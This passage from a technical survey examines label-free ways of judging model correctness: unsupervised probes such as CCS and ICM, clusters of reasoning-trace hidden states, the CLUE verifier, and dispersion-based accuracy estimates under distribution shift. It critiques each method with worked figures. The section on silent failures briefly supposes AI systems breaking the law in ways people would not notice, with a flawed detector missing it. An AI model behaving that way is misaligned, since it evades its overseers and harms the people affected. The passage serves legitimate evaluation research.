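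The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political value statements, for instance about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. These statements have no correct answer, so a good method should give them scores in the middle of its scale and save extreme scores for the maths. Let G be the scores for maths and P the scores for political statements, with averages μ_G and μ_P. The team measured relative confidence as:

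R = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

R is close to 1 if the political scores all lie near the average maths score, and 0.5 if the two sets have the same distribution. Every method without gold labels for the task had an R below 0.6, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the two averages are equal, an R of 0.6 means that the standard deviation of the political scores is about 82% of that of the maths scores, so these methods' scores were almost as decisive on values as on arithmetic.

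A summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), describes two causes. Some methods had learned to separate maths from politics, the familiar problem of clustering by topic. Bootstrapped prompting treated the political statements as factual and labelled all the liberal ones correct. That label set is highly predictable and need not contain contradictions, so ICM's score would do little to rule it out.

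Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing school maths with politics is unrealistic and made the topics easier to separate. Real sets of questions can still mix facts with values, and the labels alone would not show which questions are about facts and which are about values.

### Combining probes and adding easy labels

One proposed remedy is ensembling, which combines many probes in the hope that some of them track truth. The ensembles used up to 256 random directions or principal components. In the version without labels, each new probe classifies the training claims. If its classifications differ from the existing ensemble's on more than half of the claims, the method reverses the probe's sign before adding it. This stops the probes from cancelling each other out, but it also makes the result depend on whatever most of them have in common.

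The other remedy adds labels from an easier task. The team used simple statements that one number is larger than another, which anyone can check, and tried two ways of including them:

- **Joint training** adds the error on the easy statements to the CCS loss, so that one probe must fit the easy labels and also divide the hard claims consistently.
- **Weighting** measures each probe's AUROC on the easy statements and gives better probes more say in the ensemble. With the team's settings, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

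Labels for an easy task can be used to name the groups without any labels for the hard task. They can also rule out a direction that tracks political leaning, because political leaning does not predict which of two numbers is larger. But this requires the right direction to work on both tasks, and *How High Is 0.6?* found that probes trained only on "larger than" statements failed even on "smaller than" statements.

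The remedies helped in some cases. Ensembles of principal components followed factual correctness more than political leaning on LIAR, but they did not solve the similar problem with news comments. No combined method was reliable on every test, and all remained overconfident about political values. A user would need labels from the target task to find out which remedy had worked.

### Failures that nobody would notice

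Canavan and colleagues worry most about silent failures. Their example is using such methods to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody could check the verdicts directly, so a method that tracked the wrong property might appear to work until it caused serious harm.

The case for ICM also starts from people's inability to judge some outputs. Their labels for those outputs will be wrong, and a model trained on those labels may learn to repeat their mistakes. On the gender task, a method could lose 10 points to a distracting feature and still beat the human annotators. Comparisons with gold labels are therefore too strict for tasks where the only alternative is faulty human judgement.

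Average accuracy can hide where a method fails. Suppose a method normally picks the correct solution 85% of the time, and a professor who endorses solutions at random reduces this to 75%. Copying the professor on 29% of the pairs would produce this drop. If the professor were instead right 80% of the time, as a human expert might be, the same copying would be hard to detect because overall accuracy would only fall to about 84%. But on the pairs where the professor is wrong, accuracy would be only 61%.

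A method that outperforms people would be most valuable in those cases. The gender task shows that such a method can exist, but Wen and colleagues could establish this only because the bloggers had stated their own gender. For other tasks, the most useful test cases would be questions that people confidently got wrong and that better evidence later settled. Even a small set of these would be a better test of whether ICM's labels follow the truth or human opinion than a large benchmark on which the two usually agree.

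## Hidden states of reasoning traces

ICM judges text that already exists, but when a model solves a mathematics problem, researchers can also record its hidden states, the activations at each layer as it writes out its reasoning. This written reasoning, or trace, can run to thousands of tokens, so the hidden states may show more about the reasoning than the final answer does.

Two studies have grouped the hidden states of reasoning traces. One used a clustering algorithm without labels, and the resulting groups corresponded to solution methods. The other used labels to build the groups, then used the groups to predict correctness.

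### Clusters that follow the solution method

Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, gave 3,800 problems from five collections to eight open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote one solution per problem. The team then ran the finished text through the same model again and recorded a signature, which has three numbers for every component m of the network:

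aₘ = average of |h|

rₘ = √(average of h²)

iₘ = aₘ × ‖∇ₘL‖ / ‖θₘ‖

Here h is the component's activations, and the averages cover only the reasoning tokens. L is higher when the model assigns its own reasoning a lower probability, and ∇ₘL measures how strongly L depends on the component's parameters, θₘ. The signature therefore records how active and how influential each component was. It keeps the size of the activations but not their direction, so it could largely miss the kind of truth direction that CCS is designed to find, along which true and false statements differ in sign.

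The team clustered the signatures separately for each of the 40 combinations of model and collection:

1. Scale every signature to the same length.
2. Compress it to the 20 dimensions that hold the most variation, and scale it again.
3. Run k-means with 5 to 12 clusters and keep the number that gives the highest silhouette.

This produced 225 clusters. On the MATH collection, each of the eight models had five clusters, the lowest number allowed, so fewer clusters might have scored higher on silhouette.

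The silhouette score averaged 0.204, and in every combination it was higher than the scores of 200 random groupings with the same cluster sizes. This test is easy to pass, since k-means would beat random groupings even on data without clusters. A stricter baseline would run k-means on simulated points with the same overall spread but no clusters.

The evidence about what the clusters contain is better. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, read the five solutions nearest the centre of each cluster. A cluster passed if at least four of the five shared a specific method. With Claude, 82% of clusters passed, and with GPT, 77%. When the five solutions were instead drawn at random from other clusters in the same combination, only 6% and 11% passed. One cluster contained solutions to problems from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory, and all five that the models read turned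 the conditions into equations and eliminated variables. The models did not read solutions near the edges of the clusters, where the methods may be more mixed.

Clusters of the written reasoning followed topic much more closely than clusters of the activations did. Goudarzi and colleagues represented each trace by its word frequencies and clustered the traces the same way they had clustered the activations. The adjusted Rand index between clusters and topics was 0.38 for the text and 0.10 for the activations. However, they report no judgements of method for the text clusters, and word frequencies are a crude representation, so a good text embedding might also group solutions by method.

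To check whether the clusters depend on the problem or on the method, the team took 50 problems and either paraphrased them or asked for particular solution methods. For seven of the eight models, 70% to 84% of paraphrases stayed in the original prompt's cluster. Requests for different methods spread a problem's solutions over at least two clusters in 60% to 96% of cases.

These percentages are not directly comparable because one counts single prompts and the other counts problems with several prompts. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 72% of paraphrases stayed in the original cluster. If requests for a method stayed as often, three of them would all stay only 0.72³ ≈ 37% of the time, so up to 63% of problems would be spread over two or more clusters. The observed figure was 64%, although problems had only 2.6 such prompts on average. The gap is much larger for Ministral-8B-Instruct, where the same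 calculation gives 45% and the observed figure was 94%.

For some models at least, solution method is therefore a domain feature that can split even the solutions to a single problem.

Goudarzi and colleagues did not test the clusters against correctness in their main results or appendices. Two solutions that eliminate the same variables could share a cluster even if one contains an arithmetic error. If some methods succeed more often than others, the clusters would predict correctness to some extent, as topic clusters can. The problems come from collections with known answers, so the team could check this by counting the correct solutions in each cluster.

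### Averages built from labels

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, looked for correctness directly. CLUE stands for "Clustering and Experience-based Verification", but it uses no clustering algorithm. Its two "clusters" are the solutions that an answer checker marked as correct and those it marked as incorrect. The method works as follows:

1. Sample 32 solutions to each of many competition problems and mark them with the checker.
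2. Pick 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions at random.
3. For each one, subtract the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end.
4. Average these differences over the correct solutions and, separately, over the incorrect ones.
5. Assign a new solution to whichever average is nearer.

For a model with L layers, the change in hidden states and its distance from an average V are:

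Δh = h_end − h_start

d(Δh, V) = (1/L) Σₗ ‖Δhₗ − Vₗ‖

With a single layer, this amounts to a linear probe. If s is the success average and f the failure average, a point x is nearer to s exactly when:

x·(s − f) > (‖s‖² − ‖f‖²) / 2

The rule measures how far x lies along the line from f to s and puts the boundary halfway. Anyone can compute two such averages for any labelled data, even if all the points form one cloud, so having them is not evidence of clusters. Liang and colleagues also show plots in which the two groups separate more clearly in later layers, along with a growing distance between the averages. But activations usually get larger in later layers, so the distance would tend to grow anyway. Dividing the distance by the spread within each group would be more informative.

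The 20,000 labels show which average represents correct solutions, so CLUE has no naming problem. It is still uncertain whether the averages reflect correctness or something related to it, and whether they work on new kinds of questions.

### Accuracy and base rates

The team tested CLUE on 64 solutions to each problem in AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The solutions came from two models, Nemotron-1.5B and Polaris-4B. Accuracy alone is hard to interpret here, because a verifier that always says "correct" does well when most solutions are correct. The published rates show how many were. If r is the share of correct solutions, then:

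accuracy = r × (share of correct solutions accepted) + (1 − r) × (share of incorrect solutions rejected)

For Polaris-4B on AIME 2024, CLUE accepted 89.5% of correct solutions, rejected 51.3% of incorrect ones and had an accuracy of 81.1%. The share of solutions that were correct is therefore r = (0.811 − 0.513) / (0.895 − 0.513), or about 0.78. The table repeats the calculation for each test. A constant guess gives the same verdict on every solution.

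| Solutions | Correct ones accepted | Incorrect ones rejected | CLUE's accuracy | Best constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 72.9% | 87.4% | 80.9% | 55% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 82.9% | 86.4% | 85.2% | 66% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 89.5% | 51.3% | 81.1% | 78% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 80.7% | 70.1% | 77.7% | 72% |

CLUE's accuracy on AIME 2024 is almost the same for the two models, but it beats a constant guess by 26 points for Nemotron and only 3 for Polaris. Liang and colleagues separately report an average accuracy of 75.4% for Polaris on AIME 2025, which would reduce CLUE's lead over a constant guess there from 6 points to about 2.

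CLUE's verdicts have some value even though they are only slightly better than a constant guess. On AIME 2024, about 87% of the Polaris solutions that CLUE accepts are correct, compared with 78% of all Polaris solutions. But about four in ten of the solutions it rejects are also correct.

The average of the acceptance and rejection rates is a fairer measure, because always giving the same verdict scores 50%. CLUE scores 80% and 85% on Nemotron's solutions and 70% and 75% on Polaris's. GPT-4o judged only the text after the reasoning and used no labelled solutions. It scored 74% on Polaris's AIME 2024 solutions, slightly better than CLUE, but only 58% to 60% on the other three sets.

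Liang and colleagues also tested CLUE on WebInstruct-verified, a set of questions on subjects such as physics, law and finance. They computed new averages from labelled solutions to 5,000 of its training questions, so this did not test transfer from mathematics. CLUE's accuracy was 60.4% for Nemotron and 59.2% for Polaris. The paper lists 1,263 and 2,737 solutions for Nemotron, and 1,584 and 2,024 for Polaris, apparently the correct and incorrect ones. If so, labelling every solution "incorrect" would be right 68.4% of the time for Nemotron and 56.1% for Polaris.

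### Choosing among solutions to one problem

CLUE can also rank solutions by their distance from the success average, then either pick the nearest one or take a vote among the nearest few. The table compares these choices with a random solution and with a vote among all 64 solutions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, CLUE used its averages from mathematics.

| Model and test | Random solution | Nearest solution | Vote of all 64 | Vote of nearest 16 |
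|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 45.0% | 66.7% | 56.7% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 40.0% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, GPQA | 41.9% | 46.5% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Polaris-4B, GPQA | 55.2% | 52.5% | 56.6% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 87.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
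| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 75.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 54.9% | 56.6% | 61.1% | 62.6% |

Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. For Nemotron on AIME 2024, voting among the nearest 16 solved four more problems than the full vote. In the other five AIME rows, it solved zero to two more.

The nearest solution is compared with a random solution to the same problem. If the distance reflected only how hard a problem was, the nearest solution would be no better than the random one on average. For Nemotron on AIME 2024 it is nearly 22 points better, too large a gap for luck or difficulty to explain.

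The evidence for transfer to GPQA is much weaker. The nearest solution beat a random one by 4.6 points for Nemotron and 1.7 for DeepSeek, but did 2.7 points worse for Polaris. GPQA's most widely used version has 198 questions, so chance alone could shift these figures by 3 or 4 points. Polaris's gain from 56.6% to 59.6% is only about six questions, and its nearest solutions were worse than random ones. Liang and colleagues nevertheless cite that gain as evidence that the separation is a fundamental property of reasoning.

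### Length and truncation

Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem can differ in length. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that wrong answers from versions of Qwen3-8B tended to have longer traces on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's MATH-500 solutions into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 93.3% of solutions in its best groups, which were of medium length, and on 44.4% in the longest group. Rejecting every solution in that longest group would therefore be right more often than not, without using any activations. The pattern was much weaker for QwQ-32B and Qwen3, so length predicts correctness better for some models than for others.

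CLUE subtracts the hidden state at the start of a trace from the one at the end, and the difference may depend on the trace's length. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found that measurements of how hidden states move during a trace mix the effects of difficulty and length, and that correcting for length changes the results. Liang and colleagues compare CLUE with voting, a confidence score and GPT-4o, but not with a rule that uses length alone.

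Token limits could make the problem worse. The team capped traces at 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. A solution that reaches the cap has no final answer and counts as incorrect. If the data include such solutions, their last hidden states come from the middle of the reasoning, and CLUE could identify them as unfinished without detecting any mistake. The ranking score is especially vulnerable because it uses only the distance from the success average, so anything that makes a trace unusual will lower its rank.

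Liang and colleagues also had models read traces written by other models. Ranking Deepseek-7B's solutions by Nemotron's hidden states raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 76.7% to 80.0%, a gain of one problem. They take such results as a sign that reinforcement learning, which penalises wrong solutions, separates right from wrong more clearly than training on examples of correct reasoning does. But if one model's hidden states can help judge another model's trace, at least some of the information must be in the text, which also shows how long the trace is.

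*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) partly controls for trace length by rescaling all traces to a common length. Correct and incorrect runs of a reasoning model still differed, mostly near the end, while those of a model without reasoning training differed little. This fits CLUE's use of the final state, but the two groups of runs could still come from problems of different difficulty.

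### Difficulty

CLUE's averages may also reflect difficulty, because the team did not match the 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions by problem, and more of the correct ones will have come from easy problems. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same flaw as the algebra and geometry clusters. A model answers one question correctly in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A score that depends only on the question, and is higher for the easier one, has an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 answers but 0.5 within each question.

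Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relationship as:

AUROC(pooled) = λ × AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which both answers are to the same question. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs share a question, and the score ranks 81 of the other 82 correctly, so the total is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × (81/82) = 0.9. With 30 AIME problems and 64 solutions to each, λ is at most 1/30, so a pooled score on such a test depends almost entirely on comparisons between different problems.

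Problem difficulty alone can produce high scores for predicting whether a solution is correct. Bulut predicted whether DeepSeek-R1's solutions were correct from whether its other attempts at the same problem succeeded, without reading the solutions. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. The AUROC over 192,315 solutions was still 0.873, within the range that studies of hidden states usually report.

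### Tests within one problem

Bulut then repeated a published type of experiment with the missing control, using 256 solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to each of 128 MATH problems. A probe trained with labels had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 on hidden states from only four tokens into the reasoning. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions, its average AUROC within each problem was 0.496, which is chance level. It was no better at any of nine later points up to 512 tokens.

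When Bulut subtracted each problem's average from the hidden states, a probe trained on them did only slightly better, reaching 0.556 at most. In further checks, just three of the 22 problems showed a clear early signal. In two of those, the wrong solutions were four to six times shorter than the right ones because the model had answered with hardly any reasoning. A rule that rejects long traces would have failed on these two problems.

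CLUE uses hidden states from the end of the trace, which may contain more information about whether an answer is right. Zhou and colleagues studied models' certainty about each token on AIME and GPQA questions. For all five models and all four measures of certainty, the scores were better for predicting which questions a model would get right than for separating right from wrong answers to the same question. The information about individual answers was concentrated near the end of the trace.

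The closest test to CLUE in timing comes from Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They trained a linear probe with labels on the hidden state just before the answer, after the reasoning was complete. The questions were factual rather than mathematical. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Dataset | AUROC over all answers | AUROC within each question |
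|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 |
| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 |

The signal is much weaker within questions, but it does not disappear. Across the four datasets, the probe's AUROC within questions was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. Counting how many of the ten samples gave the same answer scored 0.637 and 0.669, respectively. Grouping matching answers, which needs no labels, was therefore about as useful for choosing an answer as a probe trained on labelled answers to 10,000 questions.

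Hidden states may also add little information beyond the text of the trace. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, from models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. A probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.740 on 73 pairs. A classifier that used only the words of the same passage did at least as well, picking the right answer in 75% of the pairs.

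*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on hard mathematics problems, although it compared solutions across problems. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both sizes of Qwen3. A classifier using eleven text features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77.

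They also found that some mistakes are much harder to detect than others. For Qwen3-8B, the probe gave a passing score to 81% of the wrong traces in which one step had made the right answer unreachable. It passed only 47% of the wrong traces in which the model could still have reached the right answer from every point they tested. CLUE's failure average combines all such mistakes, so CLUE could have a good overall rejection rate and still miss nearly all mistakes of one kind.

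A test that isolates correctness in CLUE would need to control for difficulty, truncation and length:

1. Keep only problems with both correct and incorrect solutions, and remove solutions that reached the token limit.
2. Subtract each problem's average Δh from the Δh of its solutions.
3. Compute the success and failure averages on some problems and score the solutions to others.
4. Calculate the AUROC separately for each problem, then compare it with the AUROC of length alone and of a classifier that reads the text.

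*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) follows much of this design for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it token by token. It centres the activations within each problem, projects them onto the difference between the passing and failing averages, and calculates the AUROC within problems. However, it selects the best layer using the same scores it reports, which tends to inflate the results.

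Solutions to the same problem can still use different methods, so a stricter version of the test would also compare right and wrong solutions that use the same method. Liang and colleagues already have 64 marked solutions to each test problem, so they could run the basic test without generating more.

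## Feature clusters used to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data

Some users need only an estimate of how often a model is right, not a verdict on each output. Suppose a hospital buys a program that sorts scans into ten diagnoses. The developer measured its accuracy on labelled scans from other hospitals, but this hospital's scanner produces blurrier images, and nobody has labelled any of them. Statisticians call such a change distribution shift, and they call the old data the source and the new data the target.

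Difficulty interfered with CLUE's judgments of single solutions, but it is useful for estimating a classifier's overall accuracy, because harder images lower that accuracy. Agreement between several judges is one way to estimate accuracy without labels, but the main methods below need only the classifier itself.

### The dispersion score

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, proposed a score based on clusters of features. An image's features are the activations that the classifier's final layer turns into a predicted class. The score takes four steps:

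1. Run the classifier on the unlabelled images and record each image's features and predicted class.
2. Put all images with the same predicted class in one cluster.
3. Find the centre of each cluster, μⱼ, and the centre of all the images, μ̄.
4. Measure how far the cluster centres lie from the overall centre:

S = log [Σⱼ mⱼ ‖μⱼ − μ̄‖² / (k − 1)]

Here mⱼ is the number of images in cluster j, and k is the number of classes. The sum is the total spread of the features minus the inertia, which k-means minimises.

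These clusters depend on labels indirectly, because the classifier learned its classes from labelled source data. Each cluster therefore also has a class name. When Xie and colleagues used k-means clusters instead, the score predicted accuracy less well, and the gap grew with the number of classes.

The team trained three networks on each of three sets of small photographs, then tested them on corrupted copies of the test images. For the two CIFAR sets, they used 19 corruptions, such as blur, fog and low contrast, at five strengths each, which gave 95 test sets of 10,000 images. The table shows R², the share of the variation in error between test sets that a straight-line fit to the scores accounts for.

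| Training data | Classes | Average confidence | ProjNorm | Dispersion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.916 | 0.947 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.936 | 0.985 | 0.962 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0.727 | 0.972 | 0.970 |

ProjNorm, an earlier method, trains the network further on the new images and measures how far its parameters move. It fitted slightly better on two of the three sets but took about 30 times as long.

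### Why separation can track accuracy

Blur removes the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, so their features become more alike. The classifier then makes more mistakes, and the cluster centres move closer together. To see both effects, suppose two classes have 100 images each and a single feature with a variance of 1 within each class. The classifier's boundary lies halfway between the two class averages.

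| Distance from boundary to each class average | Distance from boundary to each cluster centre | Dispersion score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.02 | 6.70 | 98% |
| 1 | 1.17 | 5.61 | 84% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 4.85 | 50% |

In the last row the classes overlap completely, but the classifier still splits the images into two clusters with separate centres. A separation of 0.80 is therefore informative only when compared with the separations for other data sets.

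The distance between the new images and the training data predicts accuracy less well. Xie and colleagues found two corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 at almost the same distance from the training images, yet the classifier was right on 61% of one and 47% of the other. Cluster compactness was also largely unrelated to error, which is a reason to be wary of the silhouette score here, since it combines compactness with separation.

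Xie and colleagues support their score with a known limit on error. For two equally common classes whose features lie a distance Δ apart (by a suitable measure), the error of the best possible classifier is at most:

0.5 / (1 + Δ/4)

The limit on error is 25% when Δ is 4 and 5% when Δ is 36, but it applies to a classifier built with knowledge of where the classes lie in the new data. The hospital's program still uses the boundaries it learned from the old data, so its error can be much higher.

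### From a correlation to an estimate

An R² of 0.97 describes how well a line fits many test sets, but the hospital has only one and needs to know how far off its estimate might be. If accuracy varies between test sets with a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error around the line is 15 × √(1 − 0.97), or about 2.6 points. The fit was weaker on three collections with natural differences, such as photographs and drawings of the same kinds of object, where R² averaged 0.84 to 0.86. With the same spread in accuracy, the typical error there would be about 6 points.

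The hospital also can't read an accuracy off a score of 5.6. It needs the line:

accuracy ≈ a + b × S

Finding a and b requires several data sets on which the classifier's accuracy is known. The scores must all come from the same classifier, because another network's features may have larger values. Doubling every feature adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the score even if no prediction changes. The data sets should also be the same size, since doubling the number of images adds about 0.69. They should cover a range of accuracies and, most importantly, include the kind of change that the hospital faces.

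Artificially corrupting images is an easy way to get such sets. A blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so one set of labels can serve for all 95 versions. But this works only for changes that somebody thought to simulate.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) tested a different kind of change in the data. It estimated accuracy by taking the classifier's accuracy on source data and subtracting the drop in its average confidence. The paper fitted a line to correct these estimates on images of familiar subtypes of each class, then applied the line to new subtypes, as when a classifier trained on some breeds of dog is shown others. The line reduced the average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, which is still large.

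Their own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), did better on these images, with an error of 10.2 points, and needs labels only for the source images. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on them. If the classifier is right on 90% of the source images and 90% have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 75% of the new images exceed 0.7, ATC estimates an accuracy of 75% on them.

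A new classifier normally needs a new line, fitted to newly collected results. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) tries to avoid this by training an estimator on labelled results from a pool of models and applying it to models outside the pool. This method still requires labels, but at an earlier stage.

### Two classes exchange meanings

In British three-phase wiring, the blue wire was live and the black wire was neutral until the mid-2000s. Britain then adopted the European colours, in which blue is neutral and black can be live. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise electrical parts from photographs of new buildings. On 1,000 test photographs, it correctly identifies all 100 blue wires, all 100 black wires and 760 of the 800 other parts, so its accuracy is 96%.

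An electrician then uses the classifier in an old building. The photographs look the same, so the classifier extracts the same features and makes the same predictions. The clusters of blue and black wires are as far apart as before, and the dispersion score is unchanged. But in this building every blue wire is live and every black one is neutral, so accuracy on those two classes falls from 100% to zero. Overall accuracy falls to 76%, while the line would still give an estimate of 96%.

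ATC would be wrong in the same way, because the classifier's confidence is unchanged too. Somebody would have to check a wire to find the error. Photographing more wires wouldn't help, just as taking more samples didn't help with the contract dated 03/04/2026.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. The wires break this assumption. Blur can break it too if it makes different objects look alike, but it then also changes the features, which the dispersion score can measure.

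Separation between clusters can increase as accuracy falls. Xie and colleagues tested the dispersion score on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a classifier. The alterations moved images into the wrong clusters and pushed the clusters further apart. When the team used a line fitted on ordinary corruptions to predict accuracy on these images, the dispersion score gave worse predictions than any of the four other label-free methods. Its squared error was nearly three times as large as when the team grouped the images by their true classes. For ordinary corruptions, using the true classes had made little difference.

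### One set of data, three accuracies

Garg and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Even with complete knowledge of the source data and its labels, and of the target data without its labels, no one can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy unless this knowledge, together with assumptions about the shift, allows only one relation between target inputs and labels.

For example, suppose a classifier diagnoses flu whenever a patient has a cough. In the source data, half the patients have flu. Of those with flu, 90% cough, and of those without it, 30% do. So 60% of all patients cough, and the classifier is right 80% of the time. Later, 78% of patients cough. There are several possible reasons:

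| What changed | Accuracy now |
|---|---|
| The clinic invited more people with coughs | 78% |
| More patients have flu | 86% |
| Smoke gave more people without flu a cough | 62% |

In the first case, called covariate shift, a coughing patient is as likely to have flu as before. In the second, called label shift, a flu patient is as likely to cough as before. Under either assumption, the clinic can calculate the new accuracy by reweighting its old labelled patients. But 78% of patients cough in all three cases, so the clinic cannot tell from the unlabelled data which calculation is right.

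Garg and colleagues conclude that no method, including ATC, works for every kind of shift. Estimates can still be good when the shift fits the method's assumptions.

### Comparisons since 2025

Newer methods often use the classifier's output probabilities instead of its features. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared twelve such measures, though not the dispersion score. The best was the nuclear norm, with an average R² of 0.984, compared with 0.891 for ATC and 0.863 for average confidence. For n images and k classes, it is the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities, P, scaled to be at most 1:

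‖P‖∗ / √(min(n, k) × n)

The nuclear norm is high when the classifier is confident and uses all its classes. With four images and two classes, it is 1 if the classifier confidently puts two images in each class, 0.71 if it confidently puts all four in one class, and 0.5 if it gives every image a 50% chance of each. Real test sets were close to a line fitted on artificially corrupted images.

The measure assumes that the classes are fairly balanced. If all four images belong to one class, a perfect classifier scores only 0.71. Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one. Average confidence remained more reliable in that test.

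The average absolute error is more useful to the hospital than R², which does not show how many points an estimate is likely to be off. The table gives this error in points for four methods, as reported in *ALSA* (2025). COT compares the predicted probabilities with an expected mix of classes, and ALSA-E and ALSA-G are two versions of the paper's own method.

| Test set | ATC | COT | ALSA-E | ALSA-G |
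|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.27 | 3.02 | 2.83 | 1.22 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 4.59 | 6.20 | 0.61 | 4.19 |
| CIFAR-10C | 2.28 | 3.18 | 5.09 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-100C | 3.85 | 2.41 | 7.26 | 6.56 |

Each method has the lowest error on exactly one test set. Several of the errors are small enough to be useful, but someone without labels would not know which method to choose.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, combine the classifier's predictions with those of a general image model trained on far more varied data, then measure how well the classifier agrees with the combined predictions. On ten benchmark data sets, the average error was 6.53 points with CLIP as the general model and 7.32 with SigLIP. The best earlier method, a variant of COT, had an error of 6.72, so the improvement is small and depends on the general model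 used. The method also assumes covariate shift, and a general model would help with the wires only if it could detect the building's age.

An average error of 6.5 points is large. If the true accuracy is 80%, labeling about 24 randomly chosen outputs gives an estimate with the same average error, whatever kind of shift has occurred. Reducing the error to 1 point would take about 1,000 labels, so label-free methods save much more labeling when they are that accurate.

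For safety, a lower limit on accuracy may be more useful than a best guess. *ODD* (2025) estimates such a limit and reports how often the true accuracy is at least that high. Its limits were closer to the true accuracy than those of the method it builds on, but the true accuracy fell below them somewhat more often.

### Estimates for language models

A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes to group by, so Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, measured the average cosine distance between all pairs of final-layer activations. From test questions that a Llama model had answered, they made sets of 100 in which the share of correct answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Sets with more correct answers had activations that were further apart on average, both on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects, and on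 a collection of science questions.

Topic could explain part of this. If a model's mistakes on MMLU are mostly in a few subjects, a set of wrong answers covers fewer topics than a set of right ones, so the model's activations for the wrong answers would lie closer together. A new set of questions about a single subject could then look difficult even if the model answered them all correctly. Comparing sets drawn from the same subject would test this explanation. The team describes the measure as a guide to relative difficulty, not a calibrated estimate of accuracy.

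A model's confidence can also help predict its performance, but this depends on the model. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), GPT-4o's average confidence on a task's unlabelled data correlated strongly with its performance on that task. For smaller models, most of the measures tested correlated little with performance.

*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) ranks data sets by a text classifier's accuracy on them, which is easier than estimating the accuracy itself. The researchers used tweets from 15 American cities and reviews of 15 kinds of product. A second model learned from labelled examples to predict when the classifier would be wrong, and they ranked the data sets by the share of errors it predicted. Using language models as the second model produced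 more consistent rankings than measuring how much the text had changed.

The rankings were more reliable when the true accuracies differed more. If each estimate has a typical error of 4 points, two cities whose accuracies differ by 10 points will be ranked correctly about 96% of the time, but this falls to 64% when they differ by 2 points.

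## Topic and skill clusters used to place a few labels

Someone who can label only a few outputs can use clusters to choose which ones. Clusters that follow topic or difficulty can help even if they don't separate right answers from wrong ones, because every judgement of correctness still comes from a label.

### Random samples within clusters

Stratified evaluation estimates a model's accuracy in three steps:

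1. Cluster the inputs without looking at any labels.
2. Label a random sample of the model's outputs in each cluster.
3. Average the clusters' results, weighting each cluster by its share of all the inputs.

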